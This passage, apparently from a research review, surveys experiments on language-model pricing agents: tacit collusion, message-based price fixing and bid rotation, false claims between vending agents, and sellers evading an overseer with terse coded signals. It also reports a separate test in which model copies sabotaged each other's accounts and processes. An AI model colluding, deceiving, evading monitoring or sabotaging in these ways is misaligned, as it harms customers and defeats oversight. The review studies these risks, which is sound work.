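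To examine whether the agents punish price cuts, Fish and colleagues estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round. Under the profit prompt, when the rival's price was 0.10 lower, the agent's price was about 0.010 lower in the next round. Under the undercutting prompt, it was 0.002 lower. Some of each change carried over into later rounds, so Fish and colleagues describe the behaviour as consistent with rewards and punishments.

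Punishments of that size would not deter a rival willing to cut its price and keep it low. Taken at face value, the estimates for the profit prompt imply that an agent eventually lowers its price by about a fifth of any lasting cut by its competitor. A seller that moved from the monopoly price to 1.66 and stayed there would then earn about 39 per round, up from 33.75. The estimates come from ordinary price movements, and a large cut might provoke a much stronger reaction. Still, two language-model agents may charge high prices mainly because neither takes the chance to profit by undercutting the other, an objection made earlier about Q-learning agents.

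### Repeated auctions

Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid against each other in a repeated first-price auction. Both valued the item at the same amount *v*. In a single auction they should both bid *v* and earn nothing, whereas two bidders that always bid close to zero would earn almost 0.5*v* each on average. After every auction, the agents learned whether they had won and what bid would have been enough to win.

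The prompt's wording again affected profits. Agents told that lower bids mean higher profits earned 0.115*v* per auction, an index of 0.23. Agents told that higher bids win more often bid about their full value and earned 0.006*v*. Each prompt had twelve runs.

For two suppliers with a cost of 60 and a reserve price of 110, the first result would correspond to a profit of about 5.75 each per tender, compared with zero under competition. The bidders in this experiment have identical values that never change, which is true of few procurement auctions. The experiment therefore leaves out the uncertainty about private costs that makes it hard for suppliers to tell whether a rival's low bid reflects aggressive bidding or low costs.

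### What the agents can see

Bichler and colleagues rebuilt this pricing experiment with a newer model, Gemini 3 Flash. With the profit prompt and a full record of past rounds, two agents reached a price index of 0.97. They also kept prices high when they sold identical goods, where theory predicts the strongest competition. In that case, customers received 15 per cent of the gains from trade, when competitive pricing would have given them nearly all.

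The results so far support Fish and colleagues. Bichler and colleagues then kept the same model and profit prompt but changed how each agent received its information and set its price. The table gives the average price index over five runs in the market with differing products.

| Set-up | Price index |
|---|---|
| Full record, rival's price visible | 0.97 |
| The same, choosing from a list of 21 prices | 1.09 |
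| The same, giving probabilities for the 21 prices | 1.07 |
| Rival's price hidden | 0.56 |
| Record replaced by a summary for each price | 0.53 |
| Rival's price hidden and record summarised | 0.31 |
| Both, with probabilities and a decision every 50 rounds | 0.14 |

Values slightly above 1 arise partly because Bichler and colleagues had to match the benchmarks to the list of prices. Results also varied widely between runs, from about 0.25 to 0.93 when only the rival's price was hidden.

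In these results, what an agent can see affects whether prices will be high at least as much as its model and prompt do. This fits the theory, because a seller has to notice a price cut to respond to it. A summary shows how well each price has sold but not which seller changed its price first. When the agents saw the full record with rival prices, they discussed the rival's behaviour in 96 to 98 per cent of their written notes. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in only 3 to 6 per cent, and wrote mostly about which prices had made money.

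Hiding rival prices does not reliably prevent high prices, however. In one run with identical goods, an agent with the full record competed against one that saw only a summary of its own results. The first agent kept returning to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The lowest price averaged 62 per cent of the way from cost to the ceiling.

When the second agent could see its rival's price, that figure rose to 98 per cent. The first agent stayed at the ceiling for the last 100 rounds, while the second matched it in two-thirds of them and undercut it slightly in the rest. The second agent took 66 per cent of the profit, and no price war followed. Bichler and colleagues call it "anchor-and-harvest" when one seller holds or keeps restoring a high price and another sells below it. They did not test whether either agent could have done better,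 so they do not claim that such patterns are equilibria.

A more capable competitor can stop a language-model agent from keeping prices high. One algorithm used each rival price to calculate what every price it could have charged would have earned. It priced just below a language-model agent and took 71 per cent of the profit. After about 200 rounds the agent stopped charging a high price, and both prices fell to about a third of the way from cost to the ceiling. GPT-4's small price responses had suggested this vulnerability to undercutting.

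Agents running on a newer model also reach high prices. Two agents on GPT-5.6 Terra, a 2026 model from OpenAI, alternated between undercutting a high price and restoring it, and the lowest price averaged 75 per cent of the way to the ceiling. With the model's reasoning mode off, the agents held the ceiling almost throughout, although in that run one agent saw a full record and the other a summary. In runs with more sellers, three agents with full records averaged 62 per cent and four held the ceiling. All of these results come from single runs, so they cannot show how prices depend on the number of sellers.

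### German petrol stations

Field evidence comes from older software. In *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2024), Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They could not see which stations had bought it, so they looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly, for example by changing prices more often and reacting faster to rivals, and treated the date of the change as the date of adoption.

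Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that do not. For example, a manager who expects business to improve might both buy the software and raise prices. The study therefore predicts a station's adoption from how widely its brand had adopted the software elsewhere, because a decision made at headquarters should depend little on conditions at one station.

Margins did not rise when a station without a nearby competitor adopted the pricing software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it, and the increase took about a year to appear. If the software had only predicted demand better, it should have helped the isolated stations too. The pattern therefore suggests that the software weakened competition, and the delay is consistent with programs that learn gradually.

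The study's estimates will be off if its method misdates adoption or counts a change of manager as adoption. The instrument fails if a brand that buys software also changes something else at its stations, such as its general pricing policy. None of these stations used a language model, and the prices do not show how their software worked. Two rivals could have bought from the same vendor, or their software could have followed a fixed rule to match the other station's price.

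Fish and colleagues cite broader, more recent evidence from Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang (2026), who found that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010 and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This evidence is harder to interpret because it lacks a comparison like the one between isolated and competing stations, so the faster growth could equally reflect better forecasts or more successful firms.

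### Do small laboratory markets overstate the risk?

Critics of these experiments usually point out that two sellers with constant costs watch each other for 300 rounds, while no new competitor enters and demand stays the same. These conditions make it easy to settle on a high price. Both sellers also usually run on the same model, and markets with different models may behave differently.

Fish and colleagues answered part of the complaint by adding random changes in demand, and prices stayed high. But these changes moved a seller's sales by only about 6 per cent at the monopoly price. Random demand makes collusion difficult mainly when a seller cannot tell whether it lost customers to a rival's secret discount or to weak demand. The agents in this experiment could tell, because they still saw each other's prices.

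The choice of opponent may exaggerate the risk more than the size of the market does. In the market with differing products, Bichler and colleagues tested their Fish-style agent against three opponents. Its price index was 1.11 against another agent of the same kind, 0.36 against a common learning algorithm called Exp3, and 0.04 against an algorithm that used the rival's price to evaluate every alternative. Each figure comes from only three to five runs, but the gap between the highest and lowest is large. A firm whose competitors use well-designed conventional software might therefore see little increase in prices.

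However, two sellers is sometimes a realistic number. A motorist may have only two petrol stations to choose between, and the German evidence points to higher margins in such places. The laboratory agents also could not send each other messages, which real agents will often be able to do.

The experiments give good reason to expect high prices where a few similar agents can see one another's prices and study the record of past rounds. The size of the increase is much less certain, because changing the prompt or the history format can move the index from near monopoly to near competition. Sealed tenders resemble the experiments less than petrol stations do, because suppliers in tenders compete with one another less often, their costs change from job to job, and the buyer decides how much of the result to publish.

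## What changes when competing agents can send each other messages?

Sellers that can only watch each other's prices have to find a common high price by trial and error. If they can send messages, one seller can propose a price, suggest who should win the next tender, or ask the others what a job would cost them. This could matter most in sealed tenders, where rivals otherwise see little of each other's behavior. But the messages are not binding, and in a first-price auction a colluding seller can still profit by undercutting the agreed bid.

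### A metals market with a channel for sellers

In the workshop paper *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five buyers and five sellers, all run by language models, trade metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot costs the seller $80 and is worth $100 to the buyer. In each round, sellers post asking prices and buyers post bids, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, the matched pair trades at the average of the two, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 give a price of $93. Each agent can trade one lot per round.

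Agrawal and colleagues told each seller its cost and asked it to maximize its company's profit by the end of the last round. Each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, who received it at the start of the next round. The researchers did not suggest coordinating in the prompt, but they expected capable models to take the channel itself as a nudge to do so.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, measured collusion by reading each seller's written reasoning and scoring it from 1 (little or no coordination) to 4 (very high). It did not see the messages. It scored 500 sampled rounds ten times each, and its scores agreed almost perfectly (0.948, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). The scores were consistent but may not be accurate, since nobody compared them with human ratings. A seller that has just read four messages from rivals is also likely to mention them in its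 plan, which could raise its score regardless of the price it then sets.

Agrawal and colleagues ran ten sessions with messages and ten without, using GPT-4.1 agents. With messages, coordination scores were higher, the sellers' average ask stayed above 90, and their asks moved closer together over time. Without messages, sellers asked for more than 90 only in about the first ten rounds. The effect on completed trades is less clear.

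| Condition | Average trade price (95% interval) | Sellers' total profit | Lots traded, roughly (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 87.71 (86.18–89.69) | 613 | 79 |
| Messages | 90.52 (88.06–92.87) | 451 | 43 |
| Messages, overseer | 86.24 (85.15–87.30) | 365 | 58 |
| Messages, pressure from CEO | 96.26 (95.84–96.60) | 378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | 96.16 (95.65–96.55) | 450 | 28 |

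The last column divides total profit by the average profit per lot, so it is only an estimate. Sellers who could talk seem to have held out for high prices and sold about half as many lots, which would explain why they earned less. The profit difference could be due to chance, because the interval for sellers without messages runs from 385 to 919. Buyers lose more than they would from higher prices alone, since a buyer who doesn't trade gains nothing. On these estimates, their combined gain falls from about 980 to about 410.

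Agrawal and colleagues take 90, halfway between cost and value, as the competitive price. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, all ten can trade at any price from 80 to 100, so an average of 90.52 is not in itself evidence of collusion. Comparing the conditions is more informative. The sellers also knew which round was the last, which in theory should have stopped them from colluding at all.

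In a further test, the sellers ran on GPT-4.1, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or on a three-two mix, and the buyers included both models. The average trade price was 91.44 with GPT-4.1 sellers, 88.63 with Claude sellers and 89.37 with the mixed group. The Claude sellers were more willing to lower their asks to get a trade. The mixed group earned the most, 638 in total. The intervals for these results all overlap. The GPT-4.1 sellers had messages in both this test and the first experiment, but earned 603 here and 451 there. Changing the buyers' models therefore moved profit about as much as removing the messages did, so the profit figures should be treated with caution.

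### An overseer and a demanding CEO

To test oversight, the researchers warned sellers that the exchange was monitoring their messages and would revoke the licence of anyone caught colluding. An overseer agent scored the messages each round. Once it gave the top score, the program limited all sellers to five characters per message for the rest of the session.

Sellers discussed prices openly at first despite the warning, and soon lost most of their channel. Some then sent a downward arrow or the word "wait". One seller planned to sound out the others "without signaling collusion or price fixing". Coordination scores, asks and trade prices fell. The average price was slightly lower than without any messages, so the threat may have had an effect beyond the loss of the channel. The experiment did not test the two separately.

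The pressure came from a note in the prompt, supposedly from the company's CEO, saying that management was tracking the seller's average trade price and would "decommission" the seller if it did not maintain healthy margins. Coordination scores were very high from the start, and the overseer no longer lowered prices. However, being judged on its average price also gives a seller a reason to refuse every low-priced trade, even if it ignores its rivals. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the sellers may have held out for high prices without colluding.

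### Price floors in an optional chat

*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a LessWrong forum post that has not been peer reviewed, tests 13 models from seven developers. Each game has three buyers and three sellers and lasts eight rounds. The agents submit sealed bids and asks and can see past trades. When the program matches a bid with an ask, the trade takes place at the midpoint between them. The agents are instructed to maximise cumulative profit. Their prompt also describes a chat service similar to WhatsApp, without suggesting what to discuss, and allows them to stay silent.

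The prompt also describes the agent as "solely" an execution algorithm and leaves risk checks to another system. An agent could take this to mean that it isn't responsible for obeying the law.

OpenAI's o3 read the game logs and scored the illegality of the agents' conduct out of 10. The share of games that scored at least 7 was 75 per cent for Grok 4, 71 per cent for DeepSeek R1, 39 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 19 per cent for Grok 3 Beta. o3 also played, and it gave 51 per cent of its own games a score of at least 7. The post does not report how many games each model played, so the precision of these percentages is unknown. It also does not give average prices with and without the chat.

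The messages leave little doubt that sellers tried to fix prices. An o4-mini seller proposed that all three sellers ask 102. Two GPT-4o sellers agreed to use bid rotation, with one asking 70 and the other 71, then swapping places in the next round.

Some sellers also stated their costs to rivals. One running on DeepSeek V3 gave its cost as 42 before proposing higher asks, and one on Claude Opus 4 mentioned a cost of 6 while urging the others to hold out for 70 or more. A bidding ring needs this information to choose its lowest-cost member, though the post does not show whether the figures were true.

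When sellers could not message one another, some made deals with buyers. A DeepSeek R1 seller told a buyer to bid 50 while the seller asked for 14, so that the program would match them and they would trade at 32. The judge scored this 10 for illegality. Such a deal exploits the matching rule and shuts out rivals, but it is not a cartel, because the seller is agreeing on a price with a customer rather than a competitor. Similar deals received high scores in the main games, so the percentages include more than price-fixing among sellers.

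### Anthropic's pricing game and the separate sabotage test

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (13 August 2026) describes an experiment in which three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private back-channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that everyone's wholesale cost was 10, warned against a price war and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. By round 3, the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

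When Anthropic removed all direct channels, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Messages made the collusion in this game explicit, but the agents could collude without them. Anthropic does not name the model used in the pricing game or report the number of runs, the prices or the profits. The account is therefore evidence that such agents can collude, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do or how much it costs customers.

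Knudsen (2026) reported in the headline of *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, an article on the Norwegian technology site Digi.no, that tests of AI agents led to price cooperation and sabotage. The sabotage happened in a separate experiment that involved no prices. Anthropic gave three copies of a model conflicting orders to rewrite the same program in different programming languages, without telling them about each other. The copies disabled each other's accounts and killed each other's processes.

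Anthropic ran 120 of these episodes per model. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. Communication does not guarantee cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, Anthropic's agents could talk but all defected at the same time, which lowered their own rewards.

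### Emails between vending businesses

Sellers in these markets had little reason to message one another except to coordinate. Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation built by Andon Labs, is more realistic because its agents have other business to discuss. Typically four agents run competing vending businesses at one location for a simulated year. They can see one another's prices, trade stock, send money and pool orders to meet a supplier's minimum. The agents are told to pursue profit and are given no rule for or against collusion or deception.

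Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, classified 2,583 emails from 20 of these simulations with 13 models. They found false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats in 12.6 per cent of the emails. About a fifth of these, roughly 68 emails or 2.6 per cent of the total, involved collusion. Pooling orders from suppliers did not count as collusion.

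In one email, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 told a rival running on Gemini 3 Pro that several operators were discussing prices. It proposed $2.50 for snacks and $3.00 for water, and offered to share supplier contacts. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) cites an earlier report by Andon Labs in which Opus 4.6 made similar proposals and later claimed privately that "my pricing coordination worked". Li and colleagues count a proposal as collusion even if prices do not change, so their figures do not measure the harm to customers.

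False claims were much more common than collusion, making up about 65 per cent of the misconduct. Most were about past payments or deliveries between the agents, and the agents could have used a banking tool to check all 137 false claims about payments. The simulation did not test reports of private costs, but a bidding ring whose members were this careless with facts might choose the wrong winner.

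The odds that an agent's email contained misconduct were also 1.65 times as high if any of the last five emails from a rival did. This association does not prove that one agent's proposal draws others in. The overall rate of misconduct remained fairly similar, at 11.5 and 10.4 per cent, when Li and colleagues replaced the judge with models from two other developers. However, the human check covered only 50 emails, labelled by one author.

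### Do agents recognise collusion, and does a ban stop it?

Some agents can evidently describe their own conduct as collusion. The seller that wanted to avoid "signaling" price-fixing had read a warning about it, but other agents received none. In the vending simulations, Li and colleagues had summaries of the reasoning behind 218 emails flagged for misconduct, and 33 of those summaries confirmed the intent, mostly to collude. *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (Neves and Bussmann, 2026) simulated two competing sellers in English and Portuguese. According to a notice from its publisher, Stanford Computational Antitrust, agents that could communicate also mimicked concerns about collusion. None of this establishes that an agent understands the law or that such concerns influence its prices.

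Recognising that something is unfair does not make most models refuse it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in a card game and a resource game a secret channel to one partner, and told them it was unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time, often acknowledging the unfairness. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but when the researchers described the same channel neutrally, Qwen accepted it 58 per cent of the time and Claude every time. Neither game was a market, but the results suggest that a model may refuse a channel labelled unfair and still accept one without that label, such as a real email account.

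Three studies tested written bans on collusion in markets where agents could not send messages, and their results conflicted. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices below the competitive level and close to cost. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, found no reliable improvement from a ban when two firms chose how much of two goods to produce. Monitoring backed by fines and suspensions cut severe market division from 50 to 5.6 per cent of runs, with 90 runs in each condition.

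*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports a third outcome in a market with the same competitive price (1.47) and monopoly price (about 1.92) as the one Fish and colleagues used.

| Instruction | Average price | Profit-gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise profit | 1.67 | 0.44 |
| The same, with notice of monitoring | 1.62 | 0.28 |
| Maximise profit and avoid collusion | 1.90 | 0.19 |
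| The same, with a definition of a cartel | 2.07 | 0.01 |

Here the ban lowered the sellers' profits but raised prices, in one version above the monopoly level. Customers were worse off, although someone looking only at the profit index would think that competition had improved.

One likely reason for the conflict is that sellers who can't exchange messages have no obvious way to obey the ban. They must charge something, and the ban doesn't specify which prices are allowed. Compliance is simpler when sellers can exchange messages, because they can refuse to discuss prices. A ban might therefore work better in that setting, but *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents* leaves that test for future work. The closest evidence comes from Agrawal and colleagues, who gave their sellers a warning, but the sellers still began by discussing prices.

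### How realistic are the incentives?

In the experiments, agents have a profit goal and, in most cases, face no penalty if someone discovers their messages. A real firm risks fines and damage to its reputation, so it might give its agent firmer rules or check the agent's emails. But it might also set margin targets much like the CEO's note, and an agent that sees the target in every prompt but never sees the compliance policy may put the target first.

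A bidding program doesn't need a way to message rivals, so a firm can leave it out. Cutting off contact is harder for a general-purpose agent that uses email, because suppliers sometimes have good reasons to contact one another, such as arranging subcontracting or a joint bid. In the vending simulations, which come closest to this situation, most emails were harmless.

Equal costs may also make agreement too easy. In the metals market and Anthropic's game, all sellers had the same cost and could gain from the same high price. In a tender for a single job, suppliers must agree on who wins, and the losers need some reason to stay out. Agents in the chat experiment proposed solving this by taking turns to win, but eight rounds are too few to tell whether they would keep to such a scheme over years of tenders.

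## Do copies of one model collude more readily than different models?

In most of the experiments so far, the competing agents were copies of one model. If the shared model caused the high prices, rivals that use models from different vendors should compete harder. But many firms may end up with the same vendor. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) cites OpenAI's April 2024 announcement that 92 per cent of Fortune 500 companies used its products, though that figure covers any use, not just pricing.

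### How a shared model can align rivals

A model may tend towards high prices before it has seen any market data, and rivals that use the same model then share that tendency. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, found that every seller running on Google's Gemini set an opening price of 3.00 in every run, and every seller running on Anthropic's Claude set one of 2.50. The tendency varies between models. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) scores nine models for collusiveness in a two-seller market, where negative scores indicate destructive competition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98 and GPT-5 scored 0.56, while every open model scored below −0.4. The prompt's wording also affects the score, since Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.72 with one prompt and 0.02 with another.

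Models from different developers can also have similar tendencies. Cao and Hu point out that developers often train smaller models to imitate leading ones, and that all the models learn from much the same business and economics texts.

Copies may also interpret the same data in the same way. If two suppliers use copies of one model to bid on the same tender, both copies may predict that the ground will be hard to dig and add a similar allowance, although neither can see the other's bid.

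Finally, an agent may expect its rival to reason as it does. An agent about to cut its price could infer that a copy looking at the same history is about to cut too, so its own cut would win few customers. Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality in 1983. Lee argues more conventionally that sellers can more easily settle on a common price, and predict how a rival will respond to a cut, when the rival follows the same decision rule. Neither Lee nor Fish and colleagues told the agents which model their rivals used, so their experiments test this explanation only indirectly.

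### How retraining could lock in high prices

Cao and Hu study two sellers that get their prices from the same model. Each seller charges either a high or a low price, and *r*, a number between 1 and 2, measures how profitable high prices are. Each seller earns 2*r* if both charge the high price and 2 if both charge the low one. If their prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 2 + *r* and the other earns *r*. With *r* = 1.6, each seller earns 3.2 if both prices are high and 2 if both are low. If the prices differ, the seller with the low price earns 3.6 and the other earns 1.6.

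| Own price | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Low | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Whatever the rival does, a seller earns 0.4 more by charging the low price.

Two parameters describe the model. The propensity θ, from 0 to 1, is its internal preference for recommending the high price. The output fidelity ρ, from 0.5 to 1, is the probability that a recommendation matches that preference. In the simplest version, the model favours the high price in a given round with probability θ, and each seller's recommendation independently matches the favoured price with probability ρ.

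If θ is 0.5 and the fidelity ρ is 0.9, a seller's rival receives a high recommendation 82 per cent of the time when the seller's own is high, and 18 per cent of the time when it is low. Over many rounds, high recommendations earn 2.91 on average and low ones 2.29. If ρ is 0.6 instead, the two sellers' recommendations are almost unrelated, and low ones earn more on average, 2.77 compared with 2.43 for high ones.

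The developer retrains the model after every batch of *b* rounds. Retraining raises the log-odds of θ, log(θ/(1 − θ)), if high recommendations earned more on average than low ones, and lowers them if they earned less. This comparison is misleading because high recommendations look profitable only when the rival usually received the same advice. In any round, a seller would have earned 0.4 more if it alone had switched to the low price.

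In this simple version, high recommendations earn more whenever the correlation between the two sellers' recommendations exceeds 2/*r* − 1, which is 0.25 here. The correlation is greatest at θ = 0.5, where it equals (2ρ − 1)². If ρ is below 0.75, the correlation never reaches 0.25 and θ falls to 0 from any starting point. If ρ is above 0.75, the outcome depends on where θ starts.

| Fidelity ρ | θ must start above | θ then settles at | Share of high recommendations |
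|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | no start is high enough | 0 | 30% |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 86% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

If θ starts below the boundary, it falls to 0. If it starts above, it stops short of 1 unless fidelity is perfect. This is because once the model nearly always favours the high price, most of the remaining low recommendations are random and reach only one seller, which profits from them.

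Cao and Hu prove this pattern for their model. Only competitive pricing is stable below a critical fidelity, but collusive pricing is also stable above it. In the collusive case, occasional low prices make the high ones harder to detect. Firms unintentionally raise fidelity when they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, close to zero to make prices reproducible.

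Infrequent retraining makes collusion more certain for a model that starts well above the boundary, because a large batch averages out the lucky streaks that might have pushed it towards low prices. The range of starting points with an uncertain outcome is proportional to 1/√*b*, where *b* is the batch size, so a batch 100 times as large makes the range about a tenth as wide.

The argument depends on sellers following the advice. With ρ = 0.9, a seller that follows it earns 3.03 per round once θ has settled, but always charging the low price would earn it 3.38, and nothing in the model punishes a seller for doing so. Cao and Hu reply that overriding an automated system takes analysts' time and disrupts the workflow, but a firm that ran a short price test would notice the gain. A later version of the paper is titled *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, which fits a mechanism without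 threats or agreement better than "collusion" does.

The developer must also learn which prices earned the most and train on that data. Cao and Hu cite default data-sharing settings at Google and Anthropic as evidence that developers collect such data. However, Anthropic's setting comes from a change to its consumer terms, and a company's pricing agent may well run under a business contract with different rules.

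### Differences in patience, data and size

Keppo, Li and colleagues, in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested which differences between sellers lower prices. Their agents ran on a small open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, in the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92. The researchers prompted patient agents to value profit in the next round at 0.95 times current profit, and impatient agents to ignore later profit. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5 per cent of the lowest price for 100 consecutive rounds.

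| Sellers | Average rounds until the run ended | Average price | Above 1.47 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one cannot see its rival's prices | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both patient, one on a smaller model (14B) | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |
| Language model and trained Q-learning program | no early end | 1.51 | 2% |
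| The same, program still learning | no early end | 1.58 | 8% |

The last two prices are the lowest on offer in round 1,000, averaged over the runs.

Unequal patience and unequal data both reduced the price, as theory predicts. A threat of future price wars does not deter a seller that ignores the future. With unequal data, a seller is tempted to undercut a rival that may not notice. If *q* is the chance that the rival notices, and *M*, *D* and *N* are a seller's profits from the shared high price, from undercutting and from competition, the seller must value next-round profit at least

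(*D* − *M*)/(*D* − *M* + *q*(*M* − *N*))

times as much as profit now. At the monopoly price in this market, that threshold is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the better-informed seller did undercut, charging 1.55 against its rival's 1.60.

It is less clear whether the difference between the sellers caused these price drops. The mixed-patience pair's price of 1.62 is about halfway between 1.47 and 1.80, as would be expected if one impatient seller had half the effect of two. The data comparison has no pair in which neither seller sees the other's prices, so it cannot separate the effect of unequal information from that of poor information.

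In a check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition, the average price was 2.31 with two patient sellers, 2.00 with unequal patience and 2.09 with unequal data. Keppo and colleagues count this as support for their result because both differences lowered the price, but all three prices are above the monopoly level. If both sellers had charged the average price, their profit-gain index would have been 0.14 with two patient sellers, 0.96 with unequal patience and 0.83 with unequal data. By that measure, the differences brought the sellers closer to monopoly profit.

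Sellers still colluded when their models differed in size. Pairing the model with a version less than half its size left the price almost unchanged, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle on one. In the run described in detail, the larger model kept its price steadier at first and the smaller one learned to follow it. Both models are versions of DeepSeek-R1 built on Alibaba's Qwen, so the result does not show whether models from different developers would collude.

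Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared mixed pairs of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with same-model pairs in a market where two firms choose quantities. Lee reports that they found broadly similar collusion in both. In Agrawal and colleagues' metals market, a mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude sellers traded at an average price between those of the two single-model groups.

Pairing a language-model agent with a different kind of algorithm affected collusion more than pairing it with a different language model. When the agent kept its price high to invite cooperation, the Q-learning program did not respond, and the agent eventually lowered its price to compete.

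Keppo and colleagues also varied the number of patient sellers, all copies of the 32B model. With three, four and five sellers, prices were 36, 11 and 3 per cent above 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, which they use as the benchmark for every result. These percentages understate the price lifts because the competitive price falls as the number of sellers rises. Lee puts it at 1.33 for four sellers, and the same demand formula gives 1.37 for three and 1.31 for five.

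| Sellers | Average rounds until the run ended | Average price | Competitive price for that number | Price lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | no early end | 1.51 (lowest price) | 1.31 | 15% |

Three copies reached the three-seller monopoly price of 2.00. Excluding the final 100 stable rounds, prices came together after roughly 95, 108 and 442 rounds with two, three and four sellers. With five, prices never stayed close together for the 100 rounds that the stopping rule requires, which Keppo and colleagues interpret as a failure to collude. However, the rule does not test whether prices are high. Two impatient sellers met it at the competitive price, while the five patient sellers did not meet it even though they all charged at least 15 per cent more than the competitive price.

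### Who raises prices and who profits

Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers ran on the cheapest models from four developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash), with reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. They could see all prices from the last 20 rounds but could not exchange messages. Lee tested eleven compositions of the seller group, each in 20 runs of 200 rounds, and measured the last 50 rounds of each run. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

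| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
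| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

Copies of the same model did not always collude. Claude and Gemini sellers earned close to monopoly profit when competing with their own copies, while half of the DeepSeek markets ended near competitive levels. The GPT sellers had the highest prices but the lowest index, because prices in most of their markets drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. Four of the 20 Gemini markets also overshot the monopoly price and stayed at the opening price of 3.00.

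Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion either. The index averaged 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Gemini and Claude reached a higher index together than either did with its own copies. Gemini and DeepSeek reached 0.73 together, above the 0.48 average of their single-model markets, while Claude and DeepSeek reached 0.33, below their average of 0.52. None of the effects of mixing two models is statistically significant after Lee's correction for seven comparisons.

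The market with one seller of each model had a much lower index than the single-model average, and the difference is significant in one of Lee's two tests even after the correction. The cause may be this market's GPT seller rather than its greater diversity. The three two-model markets with GPT average 0.07, close to the 0.02 of the four-model market. Without GPT, the two-model markets average 0.66 and the single-model ones 0.58. Lee did not run a market with one seller each on Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek plus a second seller on one of them. Such a market would show whether diversity or GPT lowered the index.

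Gemini raises market prices mainly by starting high. It opens at 3.00, cuts its price often in the first 30 rounds and then almost stops changing it, so the market settles at a high level. Claude opens at 2.50, and aggressive rivals such as DeepSeek drive its price down further before it settles too. The opening prices may depend on the prompt, which allowed prices from 0 to 5, since Claude's is the middle of that range.

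The sellers that raise prices gain less than the rivals that undercut them. In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. At those prices, a Gemini seller would earn 16.7 per round and a DeepSeek seller 19.7. On the scale used earlier, monopoly profit is now 20.1 per seller and competitive profit is 8.2. The gap lasts because Gemini rarely retaliates. After round 30, it cut its price in response to a new undercut only 22 per cent of the time.

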